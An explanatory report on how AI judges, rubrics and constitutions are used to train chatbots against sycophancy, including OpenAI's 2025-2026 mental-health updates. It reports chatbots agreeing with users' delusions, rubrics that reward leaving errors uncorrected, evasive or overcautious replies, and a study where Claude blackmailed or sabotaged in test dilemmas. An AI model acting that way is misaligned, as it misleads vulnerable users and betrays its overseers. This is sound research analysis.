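Another option is to stop training before the damage builds up. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop that doesn't require an outside judge. They gave the chatbot the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the chatbot is learning to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so they weren't useful for deciding when to stop.

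Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria for what to avoid but did not test this. TherapyGym provides some evidence, because its safety penalty works like a set of negative criteria. Rewarding good therapeutic technique was not enough to make the chatbot safe. Before training, the AI judge found that the chatbot failed to address a crisis in 60% of conversations. When Huang and colleagues trained it without the penalty, the figure rose to 70%. With a small penalty, it fell to 10%, and the average skill score was slightly higher than without the penalty (0.59 against 0.53).

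They also tested whether CBT vocabulary alone could raise the judge's scores. In 320 sessions, they more than tripled the number of CBT terms in the therapist's messages without improving the content. The average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228, and longer messages did not raise it either. The practitioners' blinded ratings showed almost the same gain in skill as the judge's, which is stronger evidence that the chatbot had learned more than how to score well with the judge. The improvement in safety was somewhat larger in the judge's ratings, where violations fell to 0.13, than in the practitioners', where they fell to 0.20.

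Fan and Yoon changed the scoring so that the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion, based on whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest becomes the score for that criterion. If "your safety matters to me" received 0.9 for satisfying the requirement but 0.1 for containing a question about safety, it would earn only 0.1. The method also pairs each prompt with a version in which one important fact differs, so a generic answer cannot satisfy both. During training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the chatbot keeps failing and rewrites criteria that prove ambiguous.

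On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations, the full method beat ordinary rubric training by 2.5 to 3.2 points for three small models. One model's score rose from 10.6 to 13.0 out of 100. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered them by 3.2. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

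The revisions also changed whose judgment the reward reflected. Training began with 10,448 criteria based on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and by the end the method had revised 45% of them at least once. Each revision had to bring the judge's marks closer to a reference panel's and pass a separate review of its meaning. But the chatbot was no longer learning from the physicians' exact words, and a developer who wanted to call the reward clinical would need clinicians to read the revised wording.

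## What changes when an AI judge works from general principles?

A developer who writes a separate rubric for each conversation needs thousands of them to relabel thousands of conversations. A constitution is a written set of general principles, such as preferring the less harmful reply, that an AI judge can apply to any conversation. Using one saves most of the writing, but the judge has to interpret each principle for specific cases, such as a user who believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head.

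### From principles to a reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers had previously rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and the resulting chatbot could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation. Fixing this with human labels would have meant collecting new ones, whereas researchers can edit the principles and have a model generate the labels again.

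The first stage produces replies for a model to imitate. The researchers took a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it messages designed to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the chatbot named an app that would do it. The researchers then instructed the chatbot to list what was harmful about its reply, and it noted the invasion of privacy. When they instructed it to rewrite the reply without the harm, it advised the user against the plan.

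Each principle was a pair of instructions. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of four rounds of rewriting. They did this for 182,831 messages, about three-quarters of them written by a model, then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful ones.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made no noticeable difference for large models, so a critique is weak evidence of why a reply changed. This stage could also miss the problem in the aircraft conversation. One instruction is to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and a judge might find none of those in reply A, which is friendly and agrees with the user.

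In the second stage, which produces the labels, the fine-tuned chatbot writes two replies to each message. A separate language model, the AI judge, then compares the replies using the conversation and one principle drawn at random from another set of 16. Under one of these principles, the judge considers which reply is less harmful and chooses what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers trained a reward model on the judge's 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

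The AI judge replaced human labels for harm but not for helpfulness. If the people judging helpfulness favored agreement, that preference could still enter the reward model through their labels.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the new method because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The people who labeled the older chatbot's training data received no such instruction.

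With too much training, the chatbot became harsh towards some users and added stock reassurance to most of its replies to harmful messages, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading replies.

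### Reading a label from token probabilities

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Google read an AI judge's label from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (a word or part of a word), so the judge does not have to write out a verdict. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF uses human feedback instead.

The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the conversation and two numbered replies. It ends with "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". Suppose reply A is listed first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to add up to one gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

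The order of the replies can affect the judge's answer, especially with smaller judges, so the researchers ask again with the order reversed. If B, now listed first, receives 0.80 after rescaling, its average over the two orders is (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60. The stored label is 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. A developer who asked only once, with A first, would have recorded A as the better reply.

A label of this kind, called a soft label, also changes what the reward model learns. The penalty for the pair becomes:

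penalty = −0.60 × ln(predicted probability of B) − 0.40 × ln(predicted probability of A)

The loss is lowest when the reward model gives B a probability of 0.60, which means B's score leads by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41 points. An ordinary label that marks B as chosen would keep pushing the scores further apart.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when they had the judge reason step by step first, it usually gave one reply a probability near 1, so they limited these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60. This made the trained chatbot's replies less extreme. Under this limit, even if the judge were certain that reply A endorsed a delusion, its label would support a lead of only 0.41 points for B.

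In the Google study's helpfulness test, human evaluators preferred the chatbot trained on AI labels to the starting model 63% of the time, and preferred the one trained on human labels to the starting model 64% of the time. In a separate harmlessness test, they judged 88% of the AI-trained chatbot's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained chatbot and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

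Lee and colleagues also trained a version without a reward model. The judge rated each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. On a summarization task, human evaluators preferred this version 60% of the time to one that used a reward model trained on labels from a judge of the same size. Scoring replies directly also avoids relying on a reward model that learned from the chatbot's early replies and can become outdated as the chatbot changes.

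In *HRLAIF*, an early study at the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT as the judge and found that its labels made a chatbot's replies more appealing but less accurate. After training, human evaluators chose the chatbot's replies more often in comparisons, but the share of replies they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%, mainly because more of them were incorrect or untruthful. ChatGPT had tended to favor detailed, well-presented replies. Its labels passed a human check 78% of the time on open questions but only 48% on multiple-choice ones.

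When the researchers gave the judge the correct answers to compare replies against, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose to 82%. The full method also improved the labels for mathematics and harmful requests, and with it satisfaction ended 2.08% above its starting point. Current judges make fewer such mistakes, but a developer can still tell the judge that aircraft cannot insert thoughts, so that its label does not depend on how persuasive reply A sounds.

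### Two principles, opposite labels

Even a judge that knows the facts needs a principle to decide how much weight to give them against comfort. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used pairs of short, opposing grading instructions. One instruction on supportiveness rewards replies that encourage users, validate their views and avoid casting doubt, and it penalizes replies that challenge the user's position. Its counterpart rewards appropriate doubt and honest criticism and penalizes false encouragement.

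Applied to the aircraft conversation, they might produce these labels (the probabilities are invented):

| Principle given to the judge | Reply A (agrees) | Reply B (grounded) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | 0.85 | 0.15 | A is better |
| Honest assessment | 0.10 | 0.90 | B is better |

Both rows use the same judge, conversation and replies. Under the first principle, relabeling would preserve the user's thumbs-up for reply A and make it look independently supported.

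A constitution could contain both principles, since each sounds reasonable alone. In Bai and colleagues' method, a random draw decides which one applies to a comparison, and the reward model isn't given that information. Over many similar conversations, it would learn roughly the average label, which here is 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B. B would then score only 0.10 points higher than A, and a slight preference for agreement elsewhere in the reward data could outweigh that difference.

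Bai and colleagues found that drawing from several principles made the reward model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout. Averaging can reduce the effect of a badly worded principle, but it can't establish whether comfort or accuracy should come first when they conflict, so the constitution has to state that priority explicitly.

Conflicts can also arise within a single principle. A wise person would probably give reply B, but a judge might think that a polite and friendly person would not contradict someone so frightened.

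### Twenty prosocial values as training rewards

The Meta researchers then tested whether such wording changes how a trained chatbot behaves. They started with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalog based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each from 1 to 5 on how likely a judge would be to make a chatbot more sycophantic by overemphasizing it. Of these, 2,072 scored at least 3, including helpfulness, thoroughness and efficiency.

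The researchers kept the 200 values with the best combination of high scores and frequent use. For each value, Claude read 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate reply, and predicted which reply a judge who strongly prioritized that value would choose. It predicted the sycophantic reply in 90% of scenarios for empathy and 55% for safety. From the 50 highest-ranked values, the researchers selected 20 that differed in meaning, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony.

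Claude Opus wrote the rubrics, each a short paragraph closer to a general principle than a clinician's checklist. Every value had one rubric that emphasized it and one that suppressed it in favor of its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics that emphasized a value rewarded it in practice. The rubric emphasizing social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The rubric emphasizing narrative integrity penalized replies that questioned the user's account, which would count against reply B.

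The researchers trained 41 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model: one for each of 40 rubrics and one with a neutral judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight replies, and GPT-OSS-120B rated them from 1 to 5 under the assigned rubric. Training favored replies that scored above the average of the eight. It ran for 1,000 steps on 30,823 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, without using the preference labels in either dataset.

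To test the trained models, the researchers used 3,328 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The grader did not see the training rubrics and relied on notes about whether each user's claim was valid. The models gave inappropriate agreement at these average rates:

| Judge used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Rubrics that emphasized a value | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
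| Rubrics that suppressed a value | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained on the emphasized version agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 percentage points, followed by narrative integrity at 4.66 and social harmony at 3.97. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. It was still widening when training stopped, so a longer run may have a larger effect.

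On average, the rubrics that discouraged agreement lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral judge, and the models trained on them still agreed inappropriately with more than a third of the messages. In a setup like this one, adding a principle in favor of candor would not have been enough to fix sycophancy.

The effects are modest, even though the researchers deliberately chose values likely to favor sycophancy. An AI model made that selection without a check against human raters, and the experiment used one small model and one training method. On the seven-step agreeableness scale, 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the neutral range, so most individual results were hard to distinguish from the neutral judge's. The stronger evidence is that all 20 pairs differed in the same direction.

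In a second experiment with 20 randomly drawn values, emphasizing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity or clinical precision reduced it. The results support the claim that a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy, but they do not show how often this happens by accident in commercial chatbots.

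The effects of the values were hard to predict from their names. Claude's rubric for context-awareness, which sounds like a quality any counselor would want, rewarded replies that matched the user's "evident worldview". A developer who has a language model expand a list of values into instructions needs to read those instructions, preferably while considering how they would apply to the aircraft conversation.

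### The case for principles

One argument for principles is that people can read them. Bai and colleagues pointed out that nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even if a company publishes them all. They also argued that developers cannot avoid choosing principles, because a chatbot trained on any set of labels follows some principles, even if nobody has written them down. They selected their own 16 principles roughly, for research, and recommended that a wider group of stakeholders develop later versions.

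Anthropic has since written a much fuller document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Anyone may copy and reuse it. Some models that Anthropic builds for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

Principles can also cover situations that a rule's author did not foresee. Suppose a rule rewards any reply that suggests contacting a doctor. This works for the original aircraft message, but if the user had just come home from a psychiatrist who had changed their medication, the advice might add nothing, and a better reply might ask how the appointment went. A principle about serving the user's real interests covers both situations, if the judge applies it sensibly.

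The best evidence that reasons matter comes from a study of a different kind of misbehavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI model resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

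In a new set of examples, the model also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. These examples reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text reduced it to about 1%. The model did the right thing in both datasets, so the improvement seems to have come from the quality of the explanations.

A dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text did equally well, although it looked much less like the test. Its users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted a reply, reread it next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit, much as in the critique-and-revision stage of 2022. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had improved test scores but not behavior on separate audits.

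In the same project, the researchers used Anthropic's existing reward model to select good examples of behavior in the dilemmas, and the results were worse than with an AI judge given specific instructions. They think the reward model was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in that setting.

These findings transfer only partly to relabeling. Most of the experiments trained models to imitate good replies rather than using rewards, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The tests measured the model's own misconduct, not its agreement with a distressed user. The researchers also consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems. The choice between principles and specific rules therefore depends partly on whether agreeing with delusions is a narrow fault or a symptom of a general tendency to please.

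### Too much discretion, or too narrow a lesson

Mu and colleagues developed their rule-based rewards partly in response to Constitutional AI. They objected that a guideline such as choosing the less harmful reply leaves the AI model "a large amount of discretion" to decide what is harmful. They argued that a company releasing a chatbot needs detailed policies on which requests to refuse and in what style.

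The Meta experiment gives this objection some support. Claude was free to decide what social harmony meant, and it wrote an instruction to leave factual errors uncorrected. But detailed rules can omit a fault, as Mu and colleagues' rules omitted agreeing with a false belief. A general principle of honesty would at least give the judge a reason to mark reply A down.

A developer can reduce both risks by adding a note on how to interpret the principles in each kind of sensitive conversation. For delusions, the developer might write that kindness means acknowledging the user's fear but never requires agreeing about its cause. The judge would still need discretion to recognize a delusion, but would no longer have to choose between comfort and accuracy.

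It is also uncertain how widely a chatbot applies what it learns from principles. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December document from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the same company seven months earlier, though the two may seem to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carried over better than other training on particular tests and older models, but they did not show that it carried over everywhere. Lindsey describes a general pattern and does not claim that every method fails. A chatbot trained on a principle of honest kindness might apply it to direct questions about delusions, yet drop it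 in a long role-play or after an hour of agreeing with the user. A developer would have to test those situations separately.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few human labels

Even carefully worded principles can leave the judge with a consistent bias. If experts label a small sample of the same comparisons, a developer can estimate that bias and subtract it.

A simple way to correct an AI judge's bias is to measure it on a sample that clinicians also label, then subtract it from the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs of replies from sensitive conversations and prefers the more agreeable reply in 30% of them. Clinicians label 500 of these pairs. In that sample, the judge preferred the agreeable reply 32% of the time and the clinicians 12%, so the judge's estimated bias is 20 points. Subtracting 20 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 10% for all 10,000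 pairs.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. They start with a standard method that trains a chatbot directly on stored pairs, without a separate reward model. As with a reward model, each pair carries a penalty that depends on its label. The corrected penalty is:

corrected penalty = average with AI labels on the large set − (average with AI labels on the small set − average with human labels on the small set)

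The part in parentheses estimates how much the AI labels distort the penalty. If the human-labeled replies came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to those that resemble the replies in the large set. The correction offsets the combined effect of the wrong labels without identifying which ones are wrong.

In the main experiments, the researchers took datasets with known labels, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small language model was the judge, and a larger one stood in for the human labelers. The table shows how often an AI evaluator preferred the trained chatbot's replies to reference replies.

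| Task and source of errors | Mixed labels, no correction | With correction | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about nine-tenths of the loss caused by bad labels when the labels were reversed at random, and about six-tenths when they came from an actual AI judge. A likely reason is that a real judge's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of conversation, which makes them harder to offset than evenly scattered errors. The third row is more realistic, although that test used no human labels.

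A second version of the method uses new replies that the chatbot writes during training. On summaries with randomly reversed labels, it raised the preference rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% when all labels were correct. The correction recovered much less of the loss here.

The number of human labels a developer needs depends partly on how often the AI judge disagrees with humans. Part of the remaining error grows with the square root of d/n, where d is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of human labels. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore shrinks that part as much as collecting four times as many human labels, so better principles and expert labels can partly substitute for each other.

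For sensitive conversations, the choice of sample matters more than its size. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that a small random sample would probably contain none, and the correction would reflect the judge's errors on ordinary topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, so the developer would have to draw the sample from sensitive conversations. Xia and colleagues tested only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work.

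The method treats the human labels as correct, no matter who supplied them. If the small sample were users' own thumbs ratings, the correction would treat a judge's preference for reply B as bias and remove it.

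## What did OpenAI do with mental-health conversations in 2025?

After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had to decide whose judgment should outweigh users' ratings. By October it had trained ChatGPT's default model to be less sycophantic in general, and then to avoid particular faults in conversations about delusion, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI published many results but only an outline of the training, so outsiders have to infer parts of the method.

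### A sycophancy score in GPT-5's training

OpenAI's quickest remedy for sycophancy in April was to change the system prompt. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published on August 7, notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect replies less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore made reducing sycophancy part of the reward.

It describes the method briefly. OpenAI took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward signal. Such a reward should penalize reply A to the aircraft user for agreeing, even if the user would have given it a thumbs-up.

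This resembles relabeling with newly written replies, but that description is partly an inference. Conversations "representative of production data" could be real ones with identifying details removed or invented ones that resemble them, and an invented conversation has no user label to replace. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or an AI judge assigned the scores, how much weight the scores had, or whether the thumbs-based reward from April was still in use. So the new score may have replaced users' clicks or only counterbalanced them.

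OpenAI still used users' preferences elsewhere in the system. A router decides whether GPT-5's fast model or its slower reasoning model answers a message, and OpenAI trained it partly on which replies users preferred and on when they switched models. These signals affect which model answers the aircraft user, but not directly what that model writes.

OpenAI probably also continued to discard some data. It describes using safety classifiers to help keep "harmful or sensitive content" out of its training data. Its only example is explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors, so it is unclear whether the classifiers also filter out messages from people in distress.

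OpenAI tested for sycophancy offline and online. Offline, it gave each model the same fixed messages, which resembled real use and could provoke a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. Online, it examined a random sample of replies from early A/B tests of the fast model. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users.

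The fast model's offline score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the two measures gave roughly similar results. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 had only learned to handle the test messages. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, and OpenAI's account of the results doesn't include a version trained without it, so how much the reward itself contributed is unknown.

The model flattered users less overall, but that did not mean it was ready for the aircraft user. In the same document, OpenAI listed emotional dependency and mental distress as areas it was still researching, and said they were hard to measure partly because they were rare. It later tested the August 15 version of the fast model on difficult conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and only 27% of the replies passed. OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly,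 so the figure is a poor guide to typical use, but it does show that serious failures remained despite a general penalty for sycophancy.

### Taxonomies, clinicians and a revised specification

OpenAI replaced the August version on October 3, 2025, and described the change on October 27 in a blog post and a short technical addendum. In the blog post, OpenAI sets out a process with five steps:

1. Define the types of potential harm.
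2. Begin to measure them, using tests, data from real conversations and research with users.
3. Have outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risks by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat where needed.

Each taxonomy is a detailed guide to one kind of sensitive conversation, covering how to recognize it and what ideal and undesired replies look like. The mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis, mania, and less severe signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental-health emergencies and their symptoms are intense. It believed its existing work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression.

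The taxonomy for emotional reliance has to separate healthy use of a chatbot from worrying use, and it counts an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations as a warning sign. In OpenAI's example, a user writes that they prefer talking to AI models over real people. A good reply thanks them, explains that the chatbot is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This accepts the compliment without endorsing the preference, much as reply B accepts the aircraft user's fear but not the explanation for it.

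More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to this work. They came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. Each contributed in one or more ways, by writing ideal replies to mental-health prompts, analyzing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general guidance. The total would include a clinician who gave only general guidance, so it does not measure how many people produced training material.

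OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company said the revision made existing goals more explicit. The model should respect users' real-world relationships, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. It should also avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress.

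That last goal addresses agreement with false beliefs, which none of the 21 propositions in OpenAI's 2024 experiment covered. But as OpenAI summarizes it, the goal applies to the aircraft user and not to someone who holds a mistaken political or medical belief and shows no distress. The sycophancy reward might still discourage agreement with that person.

### Was the October update relabeling?

Neither the blog post nor the addendum mentions replacing users' approval labels conversation by conversation. OpenAI states that the taxonomies "help us teach the model to respond more appropriately" and that it trained the model further, but it does not explain how a clinician's rating became part of the reward, or whether it did. Several procedures would fit the description:

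- **Imitation.** OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on the ideal replies that clinicians wrote. This would add expert text without changing any reward label.
- **New comparisons.** Clinicians' safety ratings could have become preference pairs for a reward model. If users had rated the same conversations, this would be relabeling in the literal sense.
- **An AI judge.** A language model could have applied the taxonomies to newly written replies during training, as in the rule-based and rubric methods.
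- **Testing only.** The ratings could have served only to check the finished model, with the training labels coming from somewhere else.

The third possibility is the most plausible main route. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-5 models with a reward based partly on compliance with a written safety policy. Adding the taxonomies to that policy would let the same reward penalize reply A and score far more replies than 170 part-time reviewers could read. But this is an inference from what OpenAI was able to do, and the company has not confirmed it in either document.

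The documents show that OpenAI studied these conversations, had clinicians write replies to prompts of this kind, and trained the model to handle them, rather than simply leaving them out. Neither document has information on whether OpenAI also threw away the old thumbs ratings from such conversations.

### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI reports the results of the October update in three ways:

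| Kind of conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Replies passing automated tests, August to October | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |
| Compared with | August version of GPT-5 | August version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

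The clinicians' figures compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. On the mental-health test, the failures counted by the automated grader fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. Because the baselines differ, this gap doesn't show that the clinicians saw less improvement than the automated grader measured. Suppose clinicians had found faults in 40% of GPT-4o's replies and about 24% of the new model's, a fall of 39%. The fall from August to October would have been 59% if they had found faults in 60% of the August model's replies, but 19% if they had found faults in 30%. OpenAI says that the experts compared the new model with "previous models", but it gives their results only for GPT-4o.

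The measures also cover different conversations. The first column gives estimates for real traffic, where OpenAI had to detect rare conversations with an imperfect filter. The second column is based on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind. The clinicians reviewed 677 replies on mental health, 630 on self-harm and 507 on emotional reliance, also from difficult conversations.

The way OpenAI chose the automated test conversations can exaggerate progress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. If two equally good models each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations and share 50 of those failures, a test made from the first model's 100 failures would give the first model 0% and the second 50%, even though both answer 90% of the full set well. Some of the rise from 27% to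 92% could come from this effect. It cannot explain the 65% fall estimated from real use, because that estimate does not depend on a set of past failures.

A second reason for caution is that the same taxonomies guided both the training and the tests. If a taxonomy leaves out a fault, the model isn't trained to avoid it and the grader doesn't count it. The model can also learn to supply something the taxonomy overvalues, such as a list of grounding exercises, and the grader will score it well. The figures from real use have the same weakness, because OpenAI uses these taxonomies to define non-compliant replies.

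The clinicians provide a partly independent check, because a person can object to something that no taxonomy mentions. They too found an improvement in every category. But they belonged to the network that had advised on the work, and OpenAI does not say whether they knew which model had written each reply. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also gives their results only as relative reductions, which don't show how common undesired replies still were. A fall of 39% could mean that they went from 50% to about 31%, or from 5% to about 3%.

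The two October documents also describe a passing reply differently. In the blog post, 92% of replies on the mental-health test are "compliant with our desired behaviors". In the addendum, OpenAI gives the result as 0.926 on "not_unsafe", a metric that checks only whether a reply contains anything the company's policy disallows. A reply that only told the aircraft user to see a doctor might meet the addendum's standard but not the blog post's.

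### Self-harm figures that do not match

The addendum's scores for mental health and emotional reliance match the blog post's apart from rounding, but its self-harm scores differ. The blog post reports one self-harm score, which rose from 77% to 91%, while the addendum reports two. The model's score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on conversations in which users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions.

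The two October scores average about 91%, which matches the blog post. Both August scores are above 80%, so no weighted average of them can give the blog post's 77%. The blog post must therefore rely on a different set of conversations or a different way of grading them. OpenAI most likely wrote another self-harm test and reported it only in the blog post, because the post refers to "new automated evaluations" and the addendum presents only its emotional-reliance and mental-health tests as new. Failures fell by 61% on the blog post's figures, but by 47% for intent and 44% for instructions on the addendum's.

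The update may also have slightly reduced factual accuracy. In the addendum, the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The addendum includes no measure of excessive caution, such as how often the new model treated a novelist's paranoid character, or a complaint about an unfair boss, as a sign of illness. Unbalanced safety labels had produced that error in OpenAI's 2024 experiment.

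### A partial reversal in November

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and repeated the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives these pass rates:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
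| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

OpenAI called the change from the October model to GPT-5.1 Instant a slight regression, but the failure rate roughly doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. GPT-5.1 Instant was still far better than the August model. OpenAI described it as more conversational than its predecessor but did not say whether this contributed to the regression.

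Results from early A/B tests were more mixed. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than the October model on mental health, slightly worse on emotional reliance and no different on self-harm. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in all three results because undesired replies are so rare that a small trial contains few of them. The offline scores are more precise, but they measure performance in something close to a worst case.

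OpenAI says its offline tests typically use a worst case, a very long conversation in which past models have already behaved badly. The aircraft conversation fits this description, because the model agrees with the user for an hour before the user pleads to be believed. A model that stops behaving badly in about nine out of ten such conversations has learned something substantial.

GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, passed only 46.6% of the mental-health test, half the rate of the default model after OpenAI's October training. Greater reasoning ability was evidently not enough to produce good replies, which strengthens the case that the improvement came from targeted training.

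The November document also shows how unstable the scores are. The same August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in October and 68.8% in the November rerun. The October update had seemed to raise the score on expressed intent to self-harm by about six points, but in the rerun the August and October models both scored 89.3%. The large improvement on mental health was almost unchanged.

### Simulated users in 2026

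A fixed test presents a finished conversation and grades only the chatbot's next reply. By early 2026, OpenAI's models did so well on some of these tests that the results were no longer informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a language model plays a difficult user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. The grader checks all of the chatbot's replies, and the score is the share of replies that do not violate policy.

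| Model and date of the test results | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, March 2026 | 83.2% | 94.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, March 2026 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, August 2026 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update), August 2026 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
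| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update to the models behind ChatGPT. The two sets can't be joined into one trend, as the middle rows show. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on self-harm in March and 81.6% in August. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

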